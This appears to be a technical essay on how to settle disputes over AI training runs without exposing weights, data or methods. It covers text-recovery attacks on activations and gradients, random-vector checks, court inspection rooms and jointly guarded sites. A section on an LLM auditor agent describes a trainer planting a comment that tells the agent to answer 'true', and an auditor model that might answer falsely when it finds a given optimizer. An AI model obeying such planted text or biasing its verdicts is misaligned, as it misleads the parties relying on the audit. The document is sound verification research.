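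The backward pass turns each multiplication Y = XW, where X holds the activations and W the weights, into two more:

G(W) = Xᵀ · G(Y)  and  G(X) = G(Y) · Wᵀ

Here G(·) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix in brackets. The first product requires the activations, the second requires the weights, and the forward multiplication requires both. The loss computation at the top of the network compares the model's predictions with the correct next tokens, so its inputs include the training text in plain form.

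### The optimizer and the data loader

Meta trained the model with AdamW, a version of Adam. For each weight w with gradient g, it updates two running averages:

m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight by roughly the learning rate times m′/√v′ and shrinks it slightly towards zero. The referee needs β₁, β₂, the learning rate and the strength of the shrinking. Anyone who sees the tensors before and after the step can calculate these settings even if they are withheld. The first equation rearranges to β₁ = (m′ − g)/(m − g), so β₁ can be found from a single weight, and the other settings can be found in the same way.

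One update reveals only one point on the learning-rate schedule. Meta's schedule rises over 8,000 steps to 8 × 10⁻⁵ and then falls along a cosine curve to 8 × 10⁻⁷ over 1.2 million steps. A rival that saw one value and guessed the shape could narrow down the possible schedules but could not identify the exact one.

A dispute over data loading need not reveal any text. If the trainer committed to its sequences in exactly the form the model reads, a Merkle proof shows that the disputed sequence belongs to the data set, and the referee sees only hashes. The referee has to read the text if the disputed operation changes it, for instance by splitting it into tokens or packing several documents into one sequence, or if the claim concerns its content, such as a promise to exclude certain material. At Meta's average of 3.94 characters per token for English, one sequence is about 32,000 characters.

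A whole batch would reveal the proportions of the training mix as well as the text. Meta's final mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. If each of the 2,048 sequences in a batch came from one category, a rival could estimate the 25% share from that batch to within about two percentage points.

### Recovering text from activations

Activations are long lists of decimals, but they can identify the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under standard assumptions about initialization and training, two different texts almost never give the same vector at their last token. They also compared about five billion pairs of texts on each of several models and found no matching vectors.

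The paper's recovery method, SIPIT, recovers a text one token at a time, from left to right. At each position, it runs the model up to the layer in question with different candidate tokens and keeps the one whose vector matches the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token texts from compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taking about two minutes per text on Mistral and nine on Llama. The method tolerates errors in the observed vector that are less than half the distance between the two closest candidate vectors.

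SIPIT needs the weights of every layer up to the observed one, and the vectors for all positions. A referee that receives the inputs to one multiplication in layer 60 cannot run the first 59 layers. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the last vector alone identifies the whole text in principle, but leave an efficient method of recovering the text from that vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between whether a single correct answer exists and how hard it is to compute.

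The first layer is an exception. Llama's design adds position information inside the attention operation, not to the token vectors beforehand, so the same token enters the first layer as the same vector wherever it occurs. Someone who sees these vectors has the text in a substitution cipher with 128,000 symbols, and can start decoding it by looking for the most frequent symbols. Anyone who also has the embedding table, which lists the vector for each token, can look up which token each vector represents.

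Fine-tuning disputes carry a greater risk because many companies fine-tune public models. The challenger can then download the starting weights, which may be close enough to the fine-tuned ones for the method to work. Early in fine-tuning, the two sets of weights will be almost identical.

### Recovering text from gradients

A referee that recomputes a weight gradient receives the activations. But two other operations, adding up gradients from different parts of the batch and the optimizer update, take in a gradient without the activations used to compute it. Researchers have studied whether such gradients expose the training text in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on private data and send only gradients to a server.

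Early attacks guessed a batch and adjusted the guess until its gradient matched the real one. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) notes that this technique, borrowed from work on images, depends heavily on the starting guess when applied to text. *DAGER* (2024) avoids guessing by using the formula G(W) = Xᵀ · G(Y). Each column of G(W) is a weighted sum of the token vectors in X. If the batch has fewer tokens than a vector has entries, those sums fill only a small part of the space of possible vectors, which contains the vectors of the batch's tokens and almost certainly no other token's vector. The attack therefore tests each token in the vocabulary against the first layer's gradient, then uses the second layer's gradient to order the tokens that pass.

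The attack recovered batches of up to 128 short texts almost perfectly from Llama-2 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries. It recovered more than 99% of the words from a batch of 32 on Llama-3.1 8B and from a single text on Llama-3 70B. On the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, it began to fail at 64 or 128 texts, depending on the data set. Larger models are more exposed to this attack because their longer vectors leave room for more tokens.

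For Llama 3.1 405B, whose vectors have 16,384 entries, the method's limit is 16,384 tokens. The full batch of 16.8 million tokens is about a thousand times larger, so the gradient that reaches the optimizer is probably safe. But a training program computes this gradient by adding up gradients from smaller portions of the batch, and a portion of one sequence has only 8,192 tokens, half the limit. If a dispute ended on the addition of two such gradients, the referee would receive a gradient vulnerable to the method.

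More recent attacks have weakened this limit and some of the possible defences:

- Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, first build a pool of likely tokens, then assemble candidate sentences, and finally look for the few sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. They tested it on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B. It reconstructed long texts much better than earlier attacks at a batch size of 16, and still recovered meaningful text at 128. They offer no guarantee for the worst case.
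- Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replace the yes-or-no test for each token with a gradual search, which copes better with noise. On Gemma-3-4B, with noise that reduced DAGER's results to almost nothing, they still recovered more than 70% of the words. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, a model that reads text in both directions, they recovered about 60% from batches of 16 sequences.
- *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. It recovers the average token vector at each position in the batch and looks for the tokens that best fit that average.

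These attacks all need more than the gradient. According to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), they usually assume full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. DAGER needs less, but still requires the embedding table and the first layer. Unlike a client in federated learning, who cannot withhold these from the server, a trainer in a dispute can keep them secret. The results therefore apply most directly to disputes over fine-tuning a public model, where the batches are also smaller. Nobody has published such a reconstruction from a frontier model's pretraining gradients without access to the model's weights.

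The trainer cannot protect its weights and data by adding noise to the disputed operation's inputs, because the referee needs the exact inputs to reproduce the recorded output bit for bit. Noise would help only if the trainer had added it during the original run, and then it would be part of the training method.

### Cutting the operation into smaller pieces

The simplest way to reveal less is to continue the bisection inside the operation. The parties can break it into smaller operations and repeat the search as often as they like, which Arun and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce the memory the referee needs.

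If two records of a multiplication differ, they differ in at least one entry of the output. That entry is the product of one row of X and one column of W:

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x₁₆₃₈₄w₁₆₃₈₄

The referee can settle the dispute with 16,384 activations and 16,384 weights, about 66 kilobytes instead of two gigabytes. Those weights are 0.000004% of the model. This requires the hash of each tensor to be the root of a Merkle tree with a separate leaf for each row or column. Stopping earlier, at a tile of 128 by 128 output entries, would require fewer hashes but would show the referee 2.1 million weights and the vectors of 128 tokens, 8.4 megabytes in all.

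RepOps fixes the order of the additions, so the parties could go further and bisect the running total within an entry. Finding the disputed entry among 436 million takes 29 comparisons, and 14 more isolate one multiplication and one addition. The referee then sees one weight, one activation, and the total before and after. Salts are essential at this level because a 32-bit total has only 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to recover an unsalted total by hashing them all. The trainer also has to hash every weight separately, about 1.7 billion hashes for one matrix. Nobody appears to have built a dispute procedure for training that goes down to this level.

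The direction of the sum determines which part of the text the referee sees. A forward dot product contains one token's complete vector, which may encode everything that came before the token. A weight gradient entry is a sum over tokens, so it exposes one number out of 16,384 for every token in the sequence. An optimizer update can be narrowed down further because AdamW treats each weight separately. The referee needs only one weight, its two averages, its gradient and the settings. This reduces 14 gigabytes to a few dozen bytes, but the referee still sees the formula and the settings.

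### Checking a product with random vectors

A spot check has no disputed entry to narrow down to, so the referee has to check the whole product. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, do this cheaply with a test that Freivalds published in 1977. To check that Y = XW, the referee picks a random vector s and tests whether

Y s = X (W s)

If Y is correct, the two sides are always equal. If Y is wrong, the matrix D = Y − XW has some entry that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if row i of D times s comes to zero, which requires

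s(j) = −(sum of the other terms in the row) / D(i, j)

At most one value of s(j) satisfies this, whatever the other entries of s are. If the referee draws each entry from a set of q values, it misses a wrong result with probability at most 1/q, and k independent tests reduce this to 1/qᵏ. Tramèr and Boneh drew from about a million values and tested twice, so the chance of missing an error in a layer was about one in a trillion.

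For one sequence and one feed-forward matrix of Llama 3.1 405B, the full product takes 7.1 trillion multiplications and the test takes 1.4 billion, about 5,000 times fewer. The test reduces disclosure by less, because a referee that runs the whole test itself still needs all of X, W and Y. If a trusted device computes t = Ws from the committed weights, the referee can check Ys = Xt without W. The vector t contains 16,384 numbers and reveals very little about the 872 million weights, but a rival that already has a candidate for W could use t to confirm a match.

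But X and Y together reveal much of W. Each token gives one linear equation for every column of the matrix, and each column has 16,384 unknowns. One sequence supplies half the equations needed. Three sequences would normally supply more than enough to solve for the entire matrix, up to rounding error. The device would therefore have to condense X and Y as well, by drawing a second random vector r and releasing only the two sides of

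rᵀY s = (rᵀX)(W s)

The left side is a single number, and the right side is the inner product of two vectors with 16,384 entries each. The chance of missing an error is at most 2/q. Tramèr and Boneh use this kind of double reduction to save work when checking batches of images.

Deriving r and s from a hash of the commitments prevents either side from choosing them freely. If an inspector could set s to one in a single position and zero elsewhere, Ws would be a column of the weight matrix, and a similar choice of r would extract one token's vector. If the trainer knew s before committing to Y, it could choose errors that the test would miss. Even with the hash, the trainer could keep changing a salt until a wrong result passed, so two tests per layer would no longer be enough. With vector entries drawn from a million values, seven tests reduce the chance of a wrong result passing to about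 1 in 10⁴² per attempt, which makes such a search impractical.

Training arithmetic is a harder problem because the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and with floating-point numbers the two sides differ slightly even when the trainer is honest. Tramèr and Boneh convert everything to whole numbers and calculate modulo a prime, which lowered their image classifiers' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They expect this to be harder in training, because the weights change greatly in size. A referee could instead accept small differences, but then it could not judge a dispute over the last bit of a result.

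### Masking the inputs

*Slalom* also addresses a case in which the referee's trusted machine is too slow for the work and has to use a faster machine that it doesn't trust. The trusted machine is an enclave in an Intel processor, and the faster one is a GPU in the same computer. Before any data arrive, the enclave picks a random vector r and computes u = rW. When it needs xW for a secret input x, it sends the GPU the sum x + r. The GPU returns

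(x + r)W = xW + rW

and the enclave subtracts u. Because the numbers wrap around at a prime, x + r is equally likely to take any value, so the GPU learns nothing about x. Each r serves only once. With masking and the random-vector test together, Tramèr and Boneh processed images 4 to 11 times as fast as the enclave could alone.

The GPU holds W throughout, so masking protects the data but not the model. Masking could be useful in a dispute over a public model fine-tuned on medical records, provided the fine-tuned weights are not secret either. In a dispute between laboratories, it would hide the text from the GPU's owner but reveal the weights.

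It also loses its speed advantage in training. The enclave computes u with the same multiplication that it wants to avoid, and gains only because it can do so in advance, when nobody is waiting. During training, W changes with every batch, and Tramèr and Boneh leave the problem open. A dispute concerns one step, so W is fixed, but each mask would serve for that one check, and preparing the masks would take as much work as redoing the multiplication. Hiding the weights with a second mask S makes this worse:

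(X + R)(W + S) = XW + XS + RW + RS

To recover XW, the enclave has to subtract three products of the same size as the one it sent out.

### Which secrets survive one disclosure

In *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) distinguish three assets a trainer may want to protect: the data, the trained model and the program that trains it. One disputed operation affects the three very differently.

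Revealing the final disputed operation leaves most of the model secret. A rival with one feed-forward matrix out of 378 cannot run the model, and the matrix is of little use in another network, whose layers were trained to work with different vectors. The matrix may still reveal where the model came from. If it closely resembles one in a public model, the trainer probably started from that model, which could be embarrassing or breach a licence. The embedding table is more useful to a rival than other matrices because it makes first-layer activations readable. The main danger to the model is repeated disputes, each of which reveals a different matrix.

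The harm from leaking training data depends on why the data are secret. A large commercial collection loses almost none of its value when one sequence leaks. But if that sequence is a patient's file, the patient suffers the full harm, and no later verdict can undo it. Activations and gradients should have the same protection as the text, at least where the other side has the weights needed to recover the text from them.

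The program is easier to expose than the weights or the data. A new optimizer rule may take years of experiments to find yet fit on one line, and a referee that recomputes a single weight's update learns the rule. A new type of layer is also exposed if the graph treats it as a single operation. If the trainer instead breaks the rule into basic public operations and keeps the committed graph hidden, the referee may see a single square root but not what comes before or after it. The trainer then can't use fused optimizer routines, which combine these operations into one.

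## Showing the secrets to the referee alone

A referee that re-runs a disputed operation always learns something, so the simplest way to protect the trainer is to let only the referee see the disputed material. The trainer gives it to a referee, a person or institution that has promised to keep it secret. The referee checks it against the trainer's commitments, re-runs the step, announces who was right, and returns or deletes what it received. This requires no new cryptography and lets the referee investigate questions that hashes cannot settle, such as whether the training code copies hidden weights out of the data. But the challenger has to accept a verdict it cannot check.

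### What the trainer hands over

How much data the referee needs depends on where the bisection stops. If the parties narrow a dispute about Llama 3.1 405B to one operation, the referee needs at most 14 gigabytes, which fit on a laptop. If they stop at a whole training step, the referee needs everything that went into that step, and the weights and Adam's averages alone take up about 4.9 terabytes. Holding these in memory takes at least 61 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. With 128 such GPUs, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, re-running the step would take about 13 minutes. This assumes the software can reproduce the order in which the original, much larger cluster added its numbers.

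Few courts or regulators own such a cluster, so the referee would probably work on rented machines or at the trainer's own site. In either case, only machines would handle most of the material. A person would need to read only the code, the settings and perhaps some samples of the data, which together may come to a few megabytes.

### Inspection under a court order

American courts often let one company's experts read another's source code, usually on an isolated computer in a locked room. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the parties applied the same method to training data. Their *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024) specifies who may read OpenAI's data, where, and what they may take away. One clause still mentions "Source Code Computers", so the parties probably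 adapted the protocol from one for source code.

OpenAI makes the data available at its San Francisco offices or another secure place it chooses. Inspectors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI receives their names at least five business days before their first visit. They show photo identification and sign a log of when they enter and leave. They work on a secured laptop that connects only to the computer holding the data. They can ask OpenAI to install their own software, and OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse. If given notice, OpenAI must also make a reasonable effort to keep the data available around the clock so that long automated searches can run.

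Phones, cameras and storage devices stay outside the room. The inspectors type notes on a separate computer and copy them onto a storage device at the end of the day, under OpenAI's supervision. They may not copy training data into the notes or write the notes in code, but they may record statistics, such as the number of search hits, and list particular files. OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.

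To take away a passage of data, inspectors put it in a "Print Request" folder with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI then has seven business days to supply a numbered copy or object that the request is excessive. If the two sides cannot agree, the court decides. Any copy that leaves the room remains "attorneys' eyes only", a label that normally keeps it from the client's own staff. Protective orders usually require the parties to return or destroy such copies when the case ends. The same court's second *Stipulation and Order* (2025) sets nearly identical rules for post-training data held by Microsoft.

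These readers are the plaintiffs' own lawyers and experts, not neutral referees, so the secrets go to people who work for the challenger. A newspaper's experts are unlikely to build a competing language model, but a rival laboratory's experts might. A dispute between laboratories would therefore need a court-appointed expert whom neither side employs.

The rule on notes would also need to change. A ban on copying protects training data because an article or a book is easy to recognise in someone's notes. A training method is harder to keep out of them. An expert who writes "the learning rate rises for 8,000 steps, then follows a cosine" has copied no code and may need that note to explain the verdict, but has still recorded part of the method. The referee could leave its notes in the room and take out only a verdict whose wording the parties had agreed in advance, but it then couldn't give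 the explanation that courts normally expect.

The two orders cover only training data. They give inspectors no access to model weights and make no provision for repeating any training.

### The Huawei centre in Britain

Britain has tried confidential reading for longer and on a larger scale. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an arrangement with the British government, which was concerned about the company's role in national networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff who read its source code had to hold the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. Government security teams had approved its new building, and Huawei's headquarters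 had accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre operated independently of Huawei.

The staff evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. But they could not be confident that the code they had read was the code running in the networks. Equipment runs binaries, files of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. To confirm that the binaries matched the source code, the centre had to build each product from source and show that the result was equivalent to the binary Huawei had shipped.

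Huawei's build process made this very difficult. Some build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and components with the same version number differed significantly. Some compilers were out of support and did not always give the same output from the same source. The centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments. By early 2019 it had achieved a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could deploy that version.

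Progress was slow. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that in 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied eight product builds whose source code the centre could link to the deployed products. Huawei also promised to extend this, from December 2020, to all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain.

A referee that only reads a trainer's code would face the same problem, because that code might not be what produced the weights. Re-running the step addresses this if the trainer kept the exact compilers, libraries and settings from the original run. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think that Chinese state interference had caused the defects at Huawei. A laboratory with equally poor records could fail a re-run even if its claim were true.

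The centre also depended on Huawei's cooperation and on access to its own building. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine requested hardware items late, and the pandemic restricted work on source code, which staff could do only on site. A contractual matter also limited which products the government could choose to examine, which displeased the Oversight Board. A referee in a training dispute would need guarantees of prompt delivery and a free choice of what to examine, or the trainer could steer it towards material that was safe to show.

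### Regulators and embedded evaluators

The EU's AI Act lets a public authority examine models directly. According to *Article 92*, the European Commission's online guide to the provision, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a general-purpose model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission's AI Office can use this power when a company's written answers are insufficient or when a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk. Companies that refuse can face fines.

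The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026. They cover the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An earlier draft would have let the Commission inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure as well as source code, as MLex reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

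Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. These duties resemble those of a confidential referee, but the Commission both investigates the company and decides the case, so the company has to show its secrets to the party that doubts its claim, though not to a competitor.

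Article 92 does not mention checkpoints or repeating a training step. Its phrase about other technical means might cover a re-run, but the Commission would have to argue for that reading. It would also need the optimizer's state and the exact batches, which a company has no reason to keep for ordinary evaluations.

AI companies have also promised access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already placed a safety tester there. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would also host embedded evaluators. As of early October, neither company appears to have published terms that would let these evaluators re-run any training.

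An embedded evaluator could still help to settle a training dispute. Re-running a recorded step shows that the record is accurate, but not that the company recorded all its runs. An evaluator who works in the building can talk to engineers, see how they schedule jobs and look for undeclared runs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting in May 2026 that the research organisation FAR.AI helped to host, notes that external evaluators can often see little of how companies develop models. It lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

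### What an honest reader remembers

All these arrangements rely on people keeping their promises not to reveal what they remember. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that human inspectors can recall what they have seen, whereas people can write a program that retains and transmits only what its job requires, and both sides can check the code.

Suppose an expert examines a disputed run and sees that the trainer fixed an instability by changing one term in the optimizer. A year later she advises another laboratory with the same problem. She could help it without repeating what she saw, by suggesting that it look at the optimizer first or by advising against an approach she knows the trainer abandoned. She may even believe the idea was her own. The trainer would have difficulty proving that the idea came from its run, because other researchers could have found the same method independently.

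In American patent cases, judges can temporarily bar a lawyer who has seen an opponent's confidential technology from drafting patents in the same field. The appeals court for patent cases set out when they may do so in *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), where it acknowledged how hard it is for people to set aside what they have learned. Under the northern California federal court's model order for patent cases, the ban ends two years after the case does.

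A similar rule could bar a referee's experts from working on training at any AI laboratory for two years. By then a learning-rate schedule may be of little use to a rival, but a new type of layer could still be valuable. The rule would also make experts harder to recruit. The Oversight Board noted that few people had both the skills and the clearance to work at the Huawei centre. People who can judge a frontier training run are probably even scarcer, and many of them work for the trainer's competitors.

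Penalties are a weak deterrent because leaks are hard to detect. If an expert who sells a method has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than twenty times what the buyer paid to deter the sale, as with a dishonest challenger. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers. If each of 38 people had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 32%.

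### Replacing the reader with a program

A program can avoid this problem if it deletes its working data and can output only a fixed set of answers. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tested a related approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Harack, they showed how organisations can inspect code together and then run it on private data from each of them.

Ordinary code is enough to answer exact questions, such as whether a re-run produces the recorded hash. It is less useful for deciding whether a training program contains a disguised copy of the weights, or whether a data set contains material the trainer promised to exclude. Those questions require judgment, which a language model might provide.

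*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes a system of this kind. In a training dispute, the challenger would send questions to an auditor, a language-model agent running in an enclave. The trainer would let the agent list, search and read its files. The challenger would receive only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter outside the language model blocks any other reply, so the challenger cannot persuade the agent to quote a file.

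The trainer sets a limit on the number of questions. Each reply is one of four possibilities and so carries at most two bits of information. Forty questions reveal at most

40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

which is far too little to extract a model's weights, but enough to identify a short recipe. A plain yes or no carries one bit, so 40 well-chosen questions could pick out one settings file from the 2⁴⁰ in the earlier guessing example. The time taken to answer could reveal more. Rowstron suggests delaying every reply to a constant time, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement this. At that rate, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

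Before the questions begin, the trainer sends the agent a signed list of the hashes of all its files. The agent stops the audit if a file it reads does not match the list. Both sides also keep a running hash of their exchange:

H(i) = H( H(i−1) ‖ q(i) ‖ a(i) )

where q(i) is the agent's i-th request and a(i) is the trainer's reply. Neither side can later change the record without changing every hash that follows. This proves which files the agent read, but not that the trainer used them in the disputed run. For that, the file hashes would have to match commitments from the time of the training.

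Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers with public code. A second agent broke five broad questions per paper into 23 to 54 simple ones, and each full audit took 20 to 85 minutes. Seven audits needed more than 40 simple questions, so a single session limited to 40 would have ended too early.

The system judged that the code implemented the paper in 18 of the 21 cases. Rowstron inspected the three exceptions, and they appeared justified. When he paired each code collection with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system rejected all 21. It also detected that his own code lacked the question limits that a draft of his paper described.

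The results were less stable on three more subjective questions, about whether the code was complete, how good it was and whether its cryptography was correct. After the switch to the wrong papers, 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed, although the code was the same. Google's coding tool Gemini CLI, with full access to the same material, gave different answers from the system's original ones in 11 of 105 cases. In one case, the system had rated the code complete, but Gemini CLI found only empty skeletons. Both used Gemini models, so they may also share errors that the comparison missed.

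These tests support using the system to compare a program with a clear description. They are weaker evidence that it would work in a dispute between laboratories, because the code was public and its owners had no reason to deceive the auditor. Rowstron also emulated the enclave on an ordinary computer and sent the data to a remote Gemini model, so the model's provider could see the data. A smaller model inside the enclave would avoid this, but would probably make worse judgments.

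### Manipulated inputs

The agent has to read files that the trainer controls, so the trainer could add a code comment telling the agent to ignore errors and answer "true" (prompt injection). Rowstron accepts that the system cannot reliably prevent this. He relies instead on preserving evidence of it. The trainer has to plant the instruction before the audit begins, and the signed record fixes which files the agent read. The challenger can also ask the agent to search for planted instructions.

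This evidence may be hard to use. The detailed log is encrypted so that only the trainer can open it, and a challenger who suspects a trick would need a court to order its release. A training set collected from the web probably contains many instructions to language models that nobody planted for the audit, so finding one would not prove an attempt to cheat.

An open model makes the attack easier, because the trainer can practise on its own copy until an instruction works. A model the trainer cannot copy is harder to fool, but the trainer must then show its secrets to a program it cannot inspect. Such a model could misuse its permitted answers, for example by answering "false" whenever it found a particular optimizer. The parties could use several models from different developers and release only the majority's answer. A dishonest result would then require most of the models to fail in the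 same way or most of their developers to collude.

Alternatively, both sides can sign the exact program, the instructions to the language model and the permitted output before the trainer supplies any data. Developers have run a prototype of this in a real enclave. The fixed agreement prevents the challenger from extracting secrets with new questions, but also from following up on a suspicious answer. The trainer also learns the test in advance and could tailor its files to the questions, unless it has to commit to its code and data before seeing them.

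### Which secrets suit this route

Weights suit referee-only disclosure well, because a machine can process them without anyone reading them. The main risk is that someone copies the files, and the trainer can limit that risk by keeping them on a computer without an outside connection. A large commercial data set is similar, as long as the referee reads only a few samples.

Personal data are less suitable for showing to a referee, because a patient has not agreed to let a court's expert read their medical file, even if the expert keeps it confidential. In such cases a program should process the text and a person should see only the result. If the claim concerns what the data contain, an automated reader could search them, but the parties would need a way to correct its mistakes without showing each other the files.

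A human referee has to understand much of the architecture, replay metadata and training schedule to set up the re-run. Disclosure may be acceptable if these details will soon be out of date and the referee agrees not to do competing work until then. Alternatively, the trainer's own engineers can set up the re-run while the referee checks only that the output matches, but this makes tricks in the code harder to find.

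A new optimizer rule or type of layer is the riskiest secret to show a human referee, because its value may outlast any agreement that binds the referee. An automated reader is better, provided that both sides agree in advance on a narrow question, such as whether the program ever writes to the weights outside the optimizer. The trainer would still have to trust the machine that runs the reader. If it doesn't, it can either withhold the method and risk losing the dispute, or prove that the step was run correctly without revealing it.

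## Re-running the step at a neutral or jointly guarded site

The trainer and the challenger each have good reason to distrust a computer supplied by the other, since it might leak the trainer's weights or give the challenger a false result. They could instead re-run the step in a room that both of them guard, where the trainer makes sure that only the verdict leaves and the challenger makes sure that the machines do the calculation correctly. Most proposals for such a room come from studies of treaties between states, where the challenger (the "verifier" in those studies) is another government. Nobody has built the full system for AI training.

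### Where to put the room

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), propose a data centre on neutral ground. A third state or an international body would run it, both sides would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. The trainer would still train in its own data centre and publish commitments as it went. If a step were disputed, the trainer would send the recorded data to the neutral site. The machines there would run a pass-or-fail test, much as in Shavit's proposal, and then delete the data.

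To re-run one step of Llama 3.1 405B, the neutral site would need the 4.9-terabyte checkpoint, the code, the replay metadata and a batch of about 67 megabytes of text. If the site has no network connection, couriers can bring the encrypted disks on one trip and the decryption keys on another. The trainer can also encrypt the keys so that only a particular machine at the site can use them.

Harack and colleagues point out that the state hosting a neutral site can always seize it by force, even if foreigners guard it like an embassy. Each side might therefore insist on the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory at the site without the other's permission. But a trainer who expected to lose could use that right to stop the test. Having several neutral sites in different countries would at least prevent any one host from demanding concessions for keeping its site open.

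Baker and colleagues describe a smaller "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The challenger supplies, secures and operates the chips, because it fears a rigged calculation. The trainer controls the room around them to prevent theft. It blocks stray cables, may line the walls with metal mesh to stop radio signals, searches people on their way out and checks that the screens show only what they should. The trainer also reads every message that leaves. If it knows which tests the challenger is running, it can work out most of the answer in advance, which leaves little room for hidden data.

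*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also relies on partial re-runs in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak. It calls such a facility "a tall order" and lists it among the projects states would have to start early.

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would put the room inside the trainer's data centre. The challenger's computers would be installed there, where the weights are kept, and no confidential data would leave the building, even in encrypted form.

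Banning even encrypted copies is reasonable because the trainer cannot take back a copy once it is outside. A thief can store it for years and wait for someone to leak the key or find a flaw in the encryption software. The destination also has to decrypt the weights to use them, so from then on they are only as safe as that site. Old weights may be worth little by the time a thief can read them, but a training method or a patient's file could still be sensitive.

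If records stay on site, a trainer with many data centres needs a room at each one, and each room is another place that could leak. Cankaya therefore also considers one shared room that serves several sites. Guards could concentrate on a single place, but the trainer would again have to send its records across the country or abroad, and he leaves open which transfer procedure the authorities would consider safe enough.

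| Location | What travels | Who could seize the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral data centre | Encrypted records, with the keys sent separately | The host state |
| Sealed room at the trainer's site | The challenger's computers and inspectors | The trainer |
| One room for several sites | Encrypted records from every other site | Whoever controls the ground it stands on |

For a dispute over one step, the sealed room looks like the best of these options. If the trainer seizes the challenger's computers, the challenger loses some hardware and knows at once, whereas a host state could copy the trainer's weights without the trainer ever finding out. The sealed room is less attractive if the challenger brings secrets of its own, such as tests it doesn't want the trainer to study, because the trainer controls the building.

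### What warhead inspections showed about electronics

Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector can measure the radiation from a container to check whether it holds a real warhead, but the measurements also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The researchers therefore developed the information barrier, a device that processes the secret measurements and releases only an agreed answer.

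Cankaya cites two such devices as precedents for his room. CIVET analysed detector readings from warheads and gave inspectors only a "go" or "no-go". It ran jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect completely. TRIS did a similar job with custom hardware built for one operation. In an isolated environment, it analysed a compressed radiation spectrum, a record of how much radiation arrives at each energy.

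These devices had a much easier task than re-running a training step. Each did one fixed calculation on readings from a detector, whereas a training step involves terabytes of data and chips that can run any program. Even so, the researchers never found a way to prove that complex electronics contained no hidden functions. According to Cankaya, three decades of work produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal chips. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

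Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits or changing the layout, by altering its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. An inspector would have great trouble seeing this even with an electron microscope. Harack and colleagues write that nobody knows how to image a leading chip without destroying it, because it has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Destroying a sample to inspect it doesn't verify the remaining chips, since nobody can prove that they are identical to it. Inspectors can reliably image some older chips with a single layer and larger features, but those are far too slow for AI.

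Cankaya recommends giving low priority to building advanced processors that two rival states can both trust. In his design, each side has to trust only its own computer. The parts that both sides must inspect are passive components that carry or block light and contain no logic. A simple fibre splitter, for example, is made of fused glass cores that an inspector can check under a microscope. If an inspector takes a part to a laboratory, staff can install a spare to keep the system working.

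### From a challenge to a verdict

The procedure relies on hashes of network traffic that Cankaya's recording devices, called taps, produce long before any dispute. The taps receive only a stream of bytes and cannot detect where one file ends and the next begins, so the trainer also keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes cover which files.

Cankaya's worked example follows a chatbot request through this system. Training is harder to record because the chips in a run exchange huge amounts of data. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample the much faster links inside it. A trainer with a Merkle tree of checkpoints could start from those commitments instead, but the challenger would then have no independent evidence that the trainer's servers produced them.

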